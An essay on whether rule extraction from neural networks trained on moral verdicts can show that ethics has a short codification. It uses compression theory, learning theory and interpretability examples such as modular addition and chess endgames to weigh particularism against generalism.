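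A long tail in a moral network's curve therefore needs a comparison. Researchers could train a similar network to decide from written accounts whether someone was in pain, and extract rules that avoid the word "pain" and its synonyms. If the pain network's curve had an equally long tail, the moral verdicts would still lack a short code in the vocabulary used, but that lack would be no reason to think ethics differs from other subjects.

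A trained network also bears on one argument for shapelessness. Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Debbie Roberts, who argues that if a matching non-evaluative classification existed, an outsider could learn to mimic how insiders apply an evaluative concept without engaging with their evaluations. She finds this implausible and thinks shapelessness readily explains why. A network that correctly predicted which new cases insiders would call cruel would seem to be such an outsider. Its success would weaken Roberts's argument, but it wouldn't prove that the matching classification exists, because the network might still fail on unfamiliar cases. A network trained on large amounts of human writing also might not count as an outsider, since that writing is full of evaluations. A cleaner test would train the network only on non-evaluative features and the insiders' verdicts.

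Väyrynen adds that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so it does not follow from the non-evaluative patterns merely being too complex for our language or thought. Someone who plots a curve and finds no short rule has to distinguish shapelessness from such complexity, which requires an account of what "too complex" means.

### A thousand volumes

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini sets a limit with his idea of a surveyable standard, one short enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. How short it must be is an empirical question. His example of an unsurveyable standard would fill 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes, a length he chose for effect, and he suspects that even one volume would be too long. The limit could also shift if evolution, genetic engineering or implants changed how our minds work.

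Guarini calculates that 1,000 volumes would hold about 200 million lines of programming, if each volume has 500 pages, each page 100 lines of text and each line four instructions. Version 4.0 of the Debian operating system is longer. If each line had ten words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take more than eleven years to read the volumes once. A standard this long might therefore be useless for conscious reflection but usable in a machine. Guarini does not claim that the mind processes very long principles outside awareness, but he does not rule it out.

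He is careful about what follows from unsurveyability. He calls a standard "thick" in a sense that depends on the limits of human cognition, and contrasts this with metaphysical thickness, which does not. Someone can accept that a moral standard is cognitively thick without accepting that it is metaphysically thick, just as someone can accept that a codification is opaque without accepting that there is none.

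The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar issue about mathematics in 1979. Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could work through by hand. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had accepted a theorem whose proof nobody could survey, and that their confidence rested partly on the empirical belief that the computer had worked properly. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept results because a genius named Simon vouches for them. Anyone who relies on an unsurveyable moral rule is in a comparable position, because even if the rule is correct, they have to trust someone or something else that it is.

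### Does practical wisdom need a short code?

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think moral principles must be within human reach. Tsu sets out the argument of their 2006 book *Principled Ethics* in order to criticise it. They argue that practically wise people, despite their limited minds, reliably notice the morally relevant features of their circumstances. Nobody could do this so reliably if the features that might be relevant were infinite in number or too many to manage, so the features must be finite and manageable, and rules can specify them. McKeever and Ridge accept holism, so their rules include conditions under which a feature stops counting, but they think these conditions can be stated in full.

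Tsu replies that the exceptions to a rule about promises multiply too fast. Coercion normally cancels a promise, but not if I coerce you into promising not to harm innocent people. Promises to kill a friend's enemy or to strangle his neighbour's cat each need another clause. A generalist can replace these clauses with the more abstract condition that what is promised must not be immoral. That condition doesn't cover a promise the other person has released you from, or a foolish promise you made to yourself. The most abstract version is that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act unless there is a good explanation of why it doesn't, and particularists are happy to accept this as a rule of thumb.

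The abstract versions are short because they leave the difficult part to the reader, who must already be able to tell what is immoral to apply the condition "unless its content is immoral." Guarini gives a reason to doubt that a short non-moral phrase could replace that condition. It is permissible for Habib to promise to take Jasmine to a parade largely because he is her father, but a stranger should not make the same promise without consulting her parents. A non-moral account would have to cover family, professional and other social relations, as well as the promises people have already permissibly made. If an extraction method's rule vocabulary includes features such as "immoral content," the curve can rise steeply because someone else has already made the moral judgments.

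Tsu also denies that reliable moral judgement implies a manageable list of relevant features. The number of features that could matter may be unlimited, but only a few are present on any occasion, and a wise person has to notice only those. The colour of your shoelaces normally doesn't matter morally, but it does if you have promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones. Similarly, an experienced art critic notices what matters in a painting without having a finite list of everything that could matter in any painting.

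The reply refutes the claim that the list must be manageable, but it doesn't rule out a finite rule. "Do what you promised" covers yellow shoelaces and every other promised thing in four words, because it refers to the content of the promise without listing the possible contents. A short code can therefore cover an unlimited number of relevant features, as long as its rules can express relations like the one between an act and a promise.

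Tsu also argues against rules that operate without our awareness. When he promises his wife to meet her for dinner, it never occurs to him to check whether someone coerced the promise. He says the mind can't be checking implicitly either, because it would then face the frame problem, the difficulty of separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In Daniel Dennett's illustration, a robot is still working through the irrelevant facts when a bomb goes off. But this objection works only if following a rule with exceptions means checking them one at a time. The promise network computes 2P − L + M in a single sum without going through a list of exceptions, so evaluating a simple broken promise takes exactly as much computation as evaluating one to which both exceptions apply.

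Networks also suggest which half of McKeever and Ridge's conclusion is stronger. A finite learner that judges reliably must have some finite way of doing so, but there is no guarantee that a person could state it, or follow it if someone did. A network with millions of weights may be very reliable without giving us any set of principles that a wise person could keep in mind.

### What would an unsurveyable rule be good for?

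Suppose researchers extracted 10,000 rules that matched a network's verdicts exactly, and those verdicts were correct in every case. The rules would determine the verdicts as fully as a single sentence could. The length of the list would not matter here, since a machine could apply it. Particularism in Berker's sense would be false, because finitely many finite principles would account for all the truths about right and wrong acts.

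People also want a code to guide them, and the 10,000 rules would be nearly useless for this on their own. Barbara Herman, a Kantian whom Tsu discusses, says that rules meant to direct people's attention to morally relevant features cannot be very complex and must therefore leave out exceptions. People who want a usable code therefore have to accept some errors. Someone who had a machine apply the full rules and followed its recommendations might act rightly every time, but without understanding why those acts were right.

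Whether the rules could explain why an act is wrong depends on how they are combined. Guarini holds that people could not use an unsurveyable account of what makes cases similar to ask for and give moral reasons. This seems right about the rules as a whole, but a single verdict may need only a few of them. With a rule set, a person could explain why an act was wrong by citing the one short rule that applied. To explain why an act was *not* wrong, they would have to show that none of the 10,000 rules applied. In a rule list, even a verdict that an act is wrong under rule 5,000 requires that the 4,999 rules before it do not apply. Someone who has found the rule that applies may also still wonder why its conditions make an act wrong. A list of unconnected rules does not explain this, which supports Tsu's demand for something that unifies them.

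A code can also let other people check a judge. They could run the 10,000 rules on a case and compare the result with the judge's verdict, which would expose favouritism or carelessness even if nobody had read all the rules. This would not establish that the rules were right, and here the comparison with the four-colour theorem fails. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version of the proof that a general proof-checking program could verify step by step. Mathematicians could accept the result without surveying the proof because the theorem fits into a sentence and they understand the laws of logic that each step must obey. No similarly short and agreed statement specifies what a correct set of moral rules must deliver. If there were one, it would itself be the code, or most of it. To check the 10,000 rules, people would have to try them on cases and compare the results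 with their own judgement, and McDowell expects every code to conflict with that judgement eventually.

### Where the human limit falls

On a plot of fidelity against complexity, the limit of what people can survey is a vertical line across the complexity axis. Only surrogates to the left of the line are short enough for a person to reason with. The curve itself doesn't determine where the line belongs. Two curves can have the same shape even if one flattens after 10 rules and the other after 10,000. If a researcher plots complexity as a percentage of the complete list, as Lal and Mithal did, the two curves may even coincide, although a person could memorise the 10 rules in an afternoon and could never master the 10,000.

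Finding the line requires experiments on readers. Psychologists could give people rule sets of increasing size and test whether they can predict the verdicts, notice a faulty rule or explain a decision. The answer would probably vary with the task. Someone deciding in an emergency can use only a few rules, whereas a hospital ethics committee with a printed code and several hours can use many more. In the previous section's invented long-tail example, fidelity was 65% at 10 rules and 85% at 300, so readers would be unable to reconstruct 35% of the network's verdicts if the limit were 10 rules and 15% if it were 300.

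The right unit of complexity is also uncertain, since people may find five rules with many conditions harder to use than twenty simple ones. Bits are convenient for theorists but may measure human effort poorly. Readers easily understand a familiar word such as "betrayal", though spelling it out in simpler features might take pages. Training, reference books or Guarini's implants could greatly increase the complexity people can handle, making some opaque codifications readable without changing the networks or their curves.

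## What does the theory of compression say about these shapes?

Bits may be a poor measure of human effort, but they let us count rules and exceptions in the same unit. We can then use compression theory to determine exactly whether another rule saves more bits on exceptions than it takes to state.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, give the example of the first ten billion digits of π. Each digit appears to occur about equally often, so a method that looks only for uneven frequencies can't compress them, yet a one-line formula generates them all. Most strings have no such formula. As *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of all n-bit strings have a complexity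 of n − c or more, because there are too few shorter programs to print them all.

For a moral network, x is the list of its verdicts, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". We want the shortest program that prints the verdicts when given the case descriptions, so the descriptions don't count toward its length. If the verdicts were 1,000 coin flips, the chance that a program more than ten bits shorter than the list could print them would be below one in a thousand. A rule set that saves hundreds of bits is therefore very strong evidence of a pattern, provided the researcher chose the language of the rules before looking at the verdicts.

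The choice of language affects the count. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a fixed translating program, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most a constant. If one language has a built-in test for betrayal and another lacks it, programs in the second need to be longer by at most the length of a definition. The constant becomes negligible as the data grow, but with only 1,000 verdicts it may be larger than everything else in the calculation. This is one reason Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, call their field more theoretical than practical.

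### Rules plus exceptions

A surrogate that makes mistakes doesn't reproduce the network's verdicts by itself. It does so once we add a list of the cases it gets wrong. The result is a two-part code, whose length is

total = bits for the rules + bits for the exceptions.

Under the minimum description length principle, the best rules are those that make this total smallest. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this principle.

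Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and each rule takes 30 bits, about the price of three conditions drawn from a vocabulary of 500 features. The number of ways to choose m exceptions from 1,000 cases is C(1000, m), so it takes log₂ C(1000, m) bits to identify them. (Stating m itself takes about ten more bits, which the table leaves out.)

| Rules | Exceptions | Bits for rules | Bits for exceptions | Total |
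|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, verdicts listed one by one | – | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 150 | 138 | 288 |
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 464 | 614 |
| 15 | 50 | 450 | 282 | 732 |

The last two rows describe one network before and after a researcher adds ten rules to the surrogate. The new rules take 300 bits to describe and save only 182 bits on listing exceptions, so the longer surrogate is the worse description. It still looks like progress on a fidelity–complexity curve, because the rules halve the exceptions and raise fidelity on these cases from 90% to 95%. Vitányi states in *Meaningful Information* that the shortest two-part code includes a regularity only if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves. A 30-bit rule therefore has to remove at least ten exceptions when 100 remain, and at least six when 20 remain.

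The answer also depends on how many cases there are. With 10,000 verdicts and the same error rates, the ten extra rules would reduce the exceptions from 1,000 to 500. The rules would still take 300 bits to state, but they would now shorten the description of the exceptions by about 1,825 bits. Rules that look like a disguised list of exceptions in a small collection of cases can turn out to be real regularities in a larger one, so we need to know the number of cases to interpret a long tail.

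### Kolmogorov's structure function

In the 1970s the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a curve that does for any string what a fidelity–complexity curve does for a network. A model of x, in his sense, is a finite set S of strings that includes x. The smaller the set, the more it tells us about x, since picking x out of S takes only log₂|S| bits. Five rules with 20 exceptions correspond to the set of all verdict lists that depart from the rules in exactly 20 cases, and picking out the right list takes the 138 bits in the table. The structure function gives the smallest remainder that any model of at most α bits can leave:

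h(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Bédard and Bergeron describe the two uninformative ends of this curve. The set of all possible lists of 1,000 verdicts takes almost no bits to describe, but picking out x from that set takes another 1,000 bits. The set that contains only x requires no further bits to pick out x, but describing the set is as hard as describing x itself, including any noise in x.

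A model and its remainder together describe x completely, so α + h(α) cannot fall below K(x), apart from a small constant. The simplest model that brings the total down to K(x) is the minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret it as all the meaningful information in the data, and treat the remainder as noise, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. Making the model more complex only moves noise into it. If the five rules with 20 exceptions are the minimal sufficient statistic in our example, copying the exceptions into the rules moves 138 bits from the remainder to the model, and the total stays at 288.

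This is where the plateau begins on a fidelity–complexity curve. Fidelity on the fitted cases can still rise from 98% to 100% as the surrogate fits the exceptions one by one. But if the exceptions have no pattern, fitting them doesn't help the surrogate predict held-out cases, so the curve for those cases stays level.

Vitányi also studies sophistication, which is the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic when the models are programs that finish on every input. Sophistication distinguishes two kinds of verdict list that both have high Kolmogorov complexity. A list of 1,000 coin flips has a complexity of about 1,000 bits but almost no sophistication, because "any list of 1,000 verdicts" is already a sufficient model. The verdicts of a judge who followed Guarini's thousand-volume standard, on enough cases to use all of it, would also be very complex, but most of that complexity would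 come from the rule, so their sophistication would be high too. Philosophers who ask whether a codification is absent or merely unsurveyable are asking about this difference.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the structure function can take essentially any shape. If a curve for the total α + h(α) never rises, starts no higher than a string's length and ends at the string's complexity, then some string of that length and complexity has that curve, to within a small error. The total can stay level over a long range and then drop suddenly, and Bédard and Bergeron interpret several such drops as several levels of structure in the data. So a curve that is flat from the tenth rule to the five-hundredth is not mathematically guaranteed to be flat at the five-hundred-and-first, and expecting it to be requires an assumption about moral verdicts.

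### Why the rule vocabulary needs limits

The theorem covers all strings that exist mathematically. In *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, Epstein (2024) argues that the structure functions of strings found in nature all have the same simple shape, which he calls flat. He shows that a string can have an elaborate structure function only if it shares a substantial amount of information with the halting sequence, an infinite sequence that records which computer programs eventually stop and that no program can compute. He then uses Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate. Roughly, this holds that a string which someone can locate in the physical world with short instructions shares little information with any sequence that a short mathematical statement defines. The halting sequence has such a definition, so natural strings, including a network's verdicts stored on a disk, should have flat structure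 functions.

"Flat" means that the total α + h(α), rather than h(α) itself, falls to K(x) almost immediately and then stays level, so that a sufficient model of x needs only a tiny number of bits. This model is nearly empty, so it doesn't give generalists a tiny rule behind every network. It amounts roughly to "one of the strings that programs of a certain length print", and the remainder has to specify which one. For our five-rule network, the five rules would end up in the remainder and would count as noise under the theory.

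Vitányi proves a related result without any postulate. If the models may be arbitrary programs, including programs that never finish on some inputs, every string has a sophistication of about zero. This is because one such program, a universal computer, can carry out any rule it receives as data. Similarly, the four-word moral code "Follow the attached instructions" fits every network perfectly, because the attached instructions can contain any rule.

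Vitányi thinks that requiring models to finish on every input is enough to restore a real distinction between rule and noise. If Epstein is right, that isn't enough for any data we could encounter, and researchers have to restrict the models much more severely. Which of them is right depends on the Independence Postulate, which nobody has proved. Vereshchagin and Shen consider whether strings without simple models appear in the "real world" to be a philosophical question.

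Both positions require some limit on the models, and a rule vocabulary provides one. When a short list of rules about promises and deaths fits a network, the fit is informative because the list could have failed, whereas "follow the attached instructions" would fit any network. But a plateau then depends on the vocabulary as well as on the verdicts. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi make a similar point in *Algorithmic Statistics* about paintings, where the meaningful part may be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests us.

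### Finding a rule and failing to find one

We can find upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity but cannot compute it, and this matters a great deal for these curves. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes how to find the bounds for a string x, such as a list of verdicts. The procedure runs every program shorter than x for a fixed number of steps, notes the shortest one that prints x, then repeats with more steps. The bound never rises, and after some finite number of steps it equals the true complexity, K(x). But we can't tell when it has reached K(x), because some shorter programs may still be running, and no general method can determine which of them will ever stop and might still print x.

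*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) gives a proof that no program can compute K(x) for every string. In outline, suppose that one could. We could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long. But it prints the string, so the string's complexity can be no greater than the program's length, which is a contradiction.

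There is also a limit on what we can prove about complexity. Finzi and colleagues cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system of proof has a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds L, even though nearly all long strings' complexity does. L is often no more than a few thousand bits, which is one or two hundred rules at 30 bits a rule. So if any program may count as a rule, a network might need millions of bits of rules, but we could never prove that it needs more than a few hundred rules.

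In rule extraction, therefore, a researcher who finds ten rules that match a network has shown that a ten-rule code exists for cases of that kind, and anyone can check this by running the rules. Failing to find such rules proves nothing about whether they exist. Generalists could therefore win the argument about a particular network with one success, but particularists could not win it with any number of failed searches. This asymmetry arises because generalists claim that a short set of rules exists and particularists claim that none does, so it is no reason to think that generalists are right.

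Limits on the rule vocabulary weaken the asymmetry. If the numbers of rule sets and cases are finite, a computer can in principle try every set, as we could for the small promise network. But there are soon too many sets to try. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million possible rules of three conditions each, and about 3 × 10²⁸ sets of five such rules. Good search programs can skip most of these, but even a completed search can show only that no short rule exists in that vocabulary.

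### A short rule that looks like no rule

Cryptography gives the most extreme example of a rule that exists but can't be found. Finzi and colleagues describe how a widely used software library produces random-looking numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key. We could build a moral judge the same way, by numbering the cases, encrypting each number with a secret 256-bit key, and calling the act wrong if the first bit of the result is 1. This judge applies a pseudorandom function, and the encryption program and the key together give a very short description of its verdicts on any number of cases.

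Someone who sees only the verdicts could not discover this. If the encryption is secure, no feasible procedure can use the verdicts on some cases to predict the verdict on another noticeably better than a coin flip. Surrogates of every practical size would match the judge on about 50% of held-out cases, so the curve would be flat, just as it would be for a judge who flipped a coin. (Secure encryption in this sense requires that some functions be easy to compute but very hard to reverse, which cryptographers accept but have not proved.) A researcher who could inspect the judge's program might read the key there, so the example applies most directly to methods such as TREPAN that learn from a network's outputs.

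A moral network that generalises, by contrast, has been trained on people's verdicts on some cases and can predict their verdicts on others. No feasible training procedure could have produced such a network if the verdicts had been pseudorandom, so they must contain some pattern that a feasible procedure can find.

That conclusion is about people's verdicts, but a surrogate imitates the network's verdicts, which might differ from people's in complicated ways. Researchers can test the network's verdicts by training a second network on them. If the second network predicts the first one's verdicts on new cases, those verdicts aren't pseudorandom either, which rules out the encrypted judge. Every less extreme form of hidden rule would remain possible. For example, the pattern might take up millions of weights and be impossible to state briefly in readable rules.

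### What an observer with limited time can learn

The encrypted judge has a low Kolmogorov complexity and appears completely random, because Kolmogorov complexity allows unlimited time for computation and real observers don't have it. Finzi and colleagues therefore put a time limit on the two-part code. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time T, they choose the one that minimises

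length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that the observer still cannot predict. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer whose time is limited in the way cryptographers assume. Such an observer can therefore learn almost nothing from the encrypted judge's verdicts.

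A time limit can also make the structure larger. In the Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how black and white cells on a grid change at each step. An observer with unlimited time could predict everything by running the rules. An observer with less time predicts better by learning which objects emerge, such as small groups of cells that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they collide. A description of these objects and their behavior is much longer than the original rules. Similarly, AlphaZero learned to play board games from only their short rules, and the resulting network is large.

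Something similar could happen in ethics. "Do whatever produces the most happiness" is a very short principle, but applying it requires a forecast of the consequences of every available act. Suppose a network had learned from a judge who made these forecasts perfectly. A surrogate that checks a few yes-or-no conditions cannot forecast anything, so to match the network it would need many rules about promises, lies and injuries, each with its own exceptions. Its curve would have a long tail even though the verdicts all followed from one short principle. But a generalist could explain away any long tail by supposing that it comes from a short principle that takes a lot of computation to apply. To be persuasive, the generalist would have to state the principle, apply it however much computation that takes, and show that it gives the same verdicts.

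Epiplexity has the advantage that researchers can estimate it. Finzi and colleagues train a network on the data and plot its loss, the number of bits needed to encode each new item, as training proceeds. The area between this curve and its final level approximates how many bits of structure the network has learned. They acknowledge that only a heuristic argument supports this way of separating structure from noise, and they offer a more rigorous method that is harder to carry out. They also define a conditional version, which counts only the structure needed to predict labels from inputs. Researchers could apply it to moral verdicts and compare the result with the length of their rule lists. If a network learned 5,000 bits of structure and the shortest accurate list took 100,000 bits, there would be a much shorter description than the list, though people might not be able to read it.

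### Compressing verdicts into cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that people could not learn moral words from a limited number of examples unless right acts shared a pattern. Learning theory makes a related idea precise. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth defined a sample compression scheme, in which a compressor receives a list of cases with their verdicts and keeps a few of them, perhaps with a few extra bits of information. A reconstructor must then use only what the compressor kept to recover the verdict on every case in the original list.

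In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with rectangles, and their example also works for a simple moral judgement. Suppose someone judges late repayments by the sum owed and the days of delay, and excuses exactly those that fall inside some upright rectangle on a chart of the two. The compressor keeps the excused cases with the smallest and largest sums and the shortest and longest delays. The reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle that contains these four cases. This rectangle gives the right verdict on every case in the list, even if the list has a million cases.

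Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any set of possible judges with a compression scheme of fixed size is learnable, meaning that a learner who sees enough examples will, with high probability, make few errors on new cases from the same source. This works because the discarded cases serve as a test. A judge reconstructed from four cases is unlikely to agree with thousands of others by luck. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) gives a formula by which about 1,730 examples are enough to learn the rectangle with at most 10% error and a 95% chance of success.

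Moran and Yehudayoff proved the converse, that everything learnable in this sense has a compression scheme whose size doesn't depend on the number of cases. The size depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases on which the possible judges can produce every combination of verdicts. In their scheme the size may grow exponentially with d. Cai and colleagues reduced the number of stored cases to the order of d² log² d, but this is still of little practical use for a flexible class of judges. If d is 1,000, the formula gives about 100 million cases, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

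These theorems support the generalist's claim that learning and compression go together, but the compressed form may consist of stored cases rather than rules. Particularists should like this, because it resembles the way a judge compares new situations with a few well-chosen precedents. Precedents can also be as compact as rules. Suppose that 40 of our 1,000 cases were enough to recover all the other verdicts. Picking them out would take about 238 bits, and recording their verdicts would take another 40. The total of 278 is slightly less than the 288 bits for five rules and 20 exceptions. Someone who applied the precedents to new cases would also need the text of all 40.

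A generalist can reply that the reconstructor supplies much of the information. Four repayments determine a million verdicts only if the reconstructor already knows that the answer is a rectangle, which is general knowledge about how such cases are judged. In the scheme of Cai and colleagues, most of the stored cases have no verdicts attached. They are used to select a set of candidate judges, who then decide each case by a weighted vote. The procedure and the stored cases together make a finite, explicit description, so the verdicts of a network that worked this way would still be codified. A particularist who follows Dancy could answer that nobody would call 40 precedents and a method of comparison a set of moral principles. An extraction method limited to "if ... then ..." rules might miss such a code altogether and yield a long tail.

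## Can a short rule look like a long tail of exceptions?

"If ... then ..." rules can miss other kinds of short code besides stored precedents. A rule may be short only in a form that the extraction method doesn't use, or the network may compute it in a way nobody thought to look for. Applying the rule may take more computation than a list of conditions can carry out, or the search may fail to find it. In each case the curve can rise as slowly as it would if the exceptions never ended. We can see this in examples where the short rule is already known.

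### Six considerations out of eleven

Suppose eleven considerations can count against an act, such as that it breaks a promise, causes pain or deceives someone. A network calls an act wrong if at least six of them apply. A person could learn this rule in seconds, and a single artificial neuron can compute it by adding eleven ones and zeros and returning "wrong" when the total is 6 or more.

Now suppose the extraction method can produce only rules of the form "if A and B and C, then wrong". Take a case in which exactly six considerations count against the act. A rule that covers this case must include all six, because a rule that left one out would also cover the case where only the other five are present, which the network doesn't classify as wrong. But a rule that includes all six covers no other case with exactly six. There are 462 ways to choose six considerations from eleven, so an exact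 rule set needs 462 rules. Lal and Mithal's method, which begins by listing the combinations of feature values whose weights pass a neuron's threshold, would also turn this neuron into 462 rules.

Smaller rule sets can approximate the network by taking the majority of only some of the considerations. For example, with three considerations the rules are "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". The table gives the fidelity of such sets over all 2,048 possible cases, weighted equally. An empty rule set scores 50%.

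| Considerations used | Rules | Conditions in each rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 75.0% |
| 7 | 35 | 4 | 80.9% |
| 9 | 126 | 5 | 87.7% |
| 11 | 462 | 6 | 100% |

Other sets of the same sizes may do somewhat better, but the gains still form a long tail. The first ten rules gain 25 percentage points, and the last 336 gain about 12, or less than 0.04 points each. Counting bits makes the network look even less rule-governed. Each rule takes about 17 bits if it marks every consideration as required, excluded or unmentioned, so the exact list takes about 8,000 bits, roughly four times the 2,048 bits needed to list every verdict. But in a language that includes "at least", about 15 bits are enough to state which considerations count and where the threshold lies.

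This example matters for ethics because many philosophers, including Ross, think of moral judgement as weighing considerations. A judge who gave each consideration a fixed weight would produce a curve like this one, so a long tail of "if ... then ..." rules is not evidence that a judge lacks fixed weights.

The remedy is to repeat the extraction with other logical forms. TREPAN, whose questions can test whether at least m of n conditions hold, could express the whole rule in one question. Vidal and Ferry describe scoring systems, common in credit and healthcare, which add up small whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. They also describe decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that separate branches can join again. An ordinary tree needs 923 questions to apply the six-of-eleven rule exactly, because each sequence of answers needs its own branch. A decision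 diagram needs only 36, because branches that reach the same question with the same number of conditions met can join.

Each logical form added to the search increases the chance of fitting the verdicts by luck. Counting bits corrects for this by including the choice of form in the rule's length, and choosing among sixteen forms adds only four bits. A richer set of features can also shorten the list of exceptions, but if a new feature is a moral term such as "betrayal", whoever applied it to the cases has already made part of the moral judgment.

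### Rules that help only in combination

Giving a present to one of two twins is unfair, while giving one to both or to neither is not. Knowing what only one twin received doesn't help you judge whether the act was fair. A parity rule extends this pattern to any number of considerations, so that an act is wrong if an odd number of them count against it. Nobody judges acts this way when there are eleven considerations, but a parity rule is the hardest test for a method that builds rules one condition at a time.

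With eleven considerations, an exact rule set needs 1,024 rules, each with eleven conditions. Any rule with fewer conditions covers equal numbers of wrong and permitted acts, so on its own it is no improvement on the empty rule set. A search that keeps whichever rule helps most will therefore pick rules with all eleven conditions, each of which settles one case and adds 0.05 points. This produces a straight line, which we earlier read as a sign that no rule is shorter than the list.

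Much better rule sets exist. One splits the considerations into a group of six and a group of five, and classifies an act as wrong if the count in either group is odd. It takes 32 rules for the first group and 16 for the second, and it matches the network in 75% of cases. If we add the rules in that order, the first 32 don't improve the match and the other 16 raise it by 25 percentage points, so a researcher who stopped after thirty rules would miss the improvement. A decision diagram can apply the exact rule with 21 questions because it only tracks whether the count so far is odd or even, while an ordinary tree needs 2,047.

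### Addition on a circle

In these examples we chose the short rule and knew how the network might compute it, but a trained network may arrive at a method its makers did not expect. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and failed on the others. Much later in training, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too.

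Extracted rules might take the form "if the first number is 100 and the second is 50, the answer is 37". Changing either number changes the answer, so each pair needs its own rule. An exact list has 12,769 rules, and each adds less than 0.01 percentage points of fidelity. On held-out pairs, a list fitted to the training pairs would do no better than guessing, which is right once in 113 attempts. But the network answered thousands of unseen pairs correctly, which it could not have done if it had only stored a list. When a network generalises much better than its surrogates, that is a sign that the surrogates have missed something.

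Nanda and colleagues found out what by studying the network's weights and inner activity. Picture a clock face with 113 hours. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. Full turns drop out by themselves, which takes care of the remainder. The network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of such angles. It combines them with the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum that students learn in trigonometry, then scores each possible answer c by roughly

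score(c) = the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Here k takes five values, giving five terms that behave like clocks running at different speeds. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one term, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell the two apart reliably. Adding the five terms separates the right answer from the rest because a different wrong answer comes second on each term.

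To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform markedly worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. These results are much stronger evidence than a good match on test cases, because they concern how the network reaches its answers.

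A moral network would be harder to analyze than this example. Everyone already knew a short description of the correct answers ("add and take the remainder"), and a surrogate whose vocabulary included arithmetic would have matched the network at once. No one knows what the corresponding description of moral verdicts would be. Nanda and colleagues also report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, even for one small network with one simple task.

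Researchers who look inside a network also have to choose a vocabulary. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, studied a similar network that multiplies instead of adding. Earlier researchers had looked for repeating patterns in such networks and reported that the networks used all the frequencies, with no small set standing out. They had arranged the numbers in their usual order, whereas Nguyen arranged them as powers of 3. Multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents (3¹ × 3² = 3³), so the clock method works again. In the new order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the network's 512 inner neurons each followed mainly a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

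The weights were the same in both analyses, so the apparent complexity came from the description. Nguyen could find the right order because mathematicians have long known how multiplication relates to addition. Researchers have revised their account even for addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks that use the clock method with networks that seemed to use a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and concludes that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure.

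### Rules that take a long time to apply

A rule can be short to state but hard to capture with a list of conditions. This is true of a chess endgame, and it might be true of the principle of producing the most happiness. *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem* (2021) describes a well-known collection of positions in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. Six coordinates describe each position, two for each piece. The label is the number of moves White needs to force checkmate, from zero to sixteen, or "draw".

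The rules of chess determine every label. There are fewer than 250,000 ways to place three pieces on the board, so a short program can compute the labels exactly by working backwards from the checkmates. It marks the positions from which White can reach a checkmate in one move, then those from which White can force one of the marked positions, and so on.

A surrogate that sees only the coordinates has a much harder task. In one example from the collection, White's king is on a1, the rook is on b3 and Black's king is on c2, with Black to move. The game is a draw because Black can take the rook. If White's king were on a2, it would protect the rook and White would win. To a chess player, the difference is whether the rook has a defender. But even "Black's king is next to the rook" covers 420 pairs of squares, and a surrogate whose vocabulary is single squares needs a rule for each pair.

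Adding "next to" and "defended" to the vocabulary would help with the draws, but it would not give the number of moves White needs to win. That depends on Black's best replies, White's replies to those, and so on for up to sixteen moves. The short program computes the answer by searching all these possibilities, while a list of conditions on the current position has to store the results.

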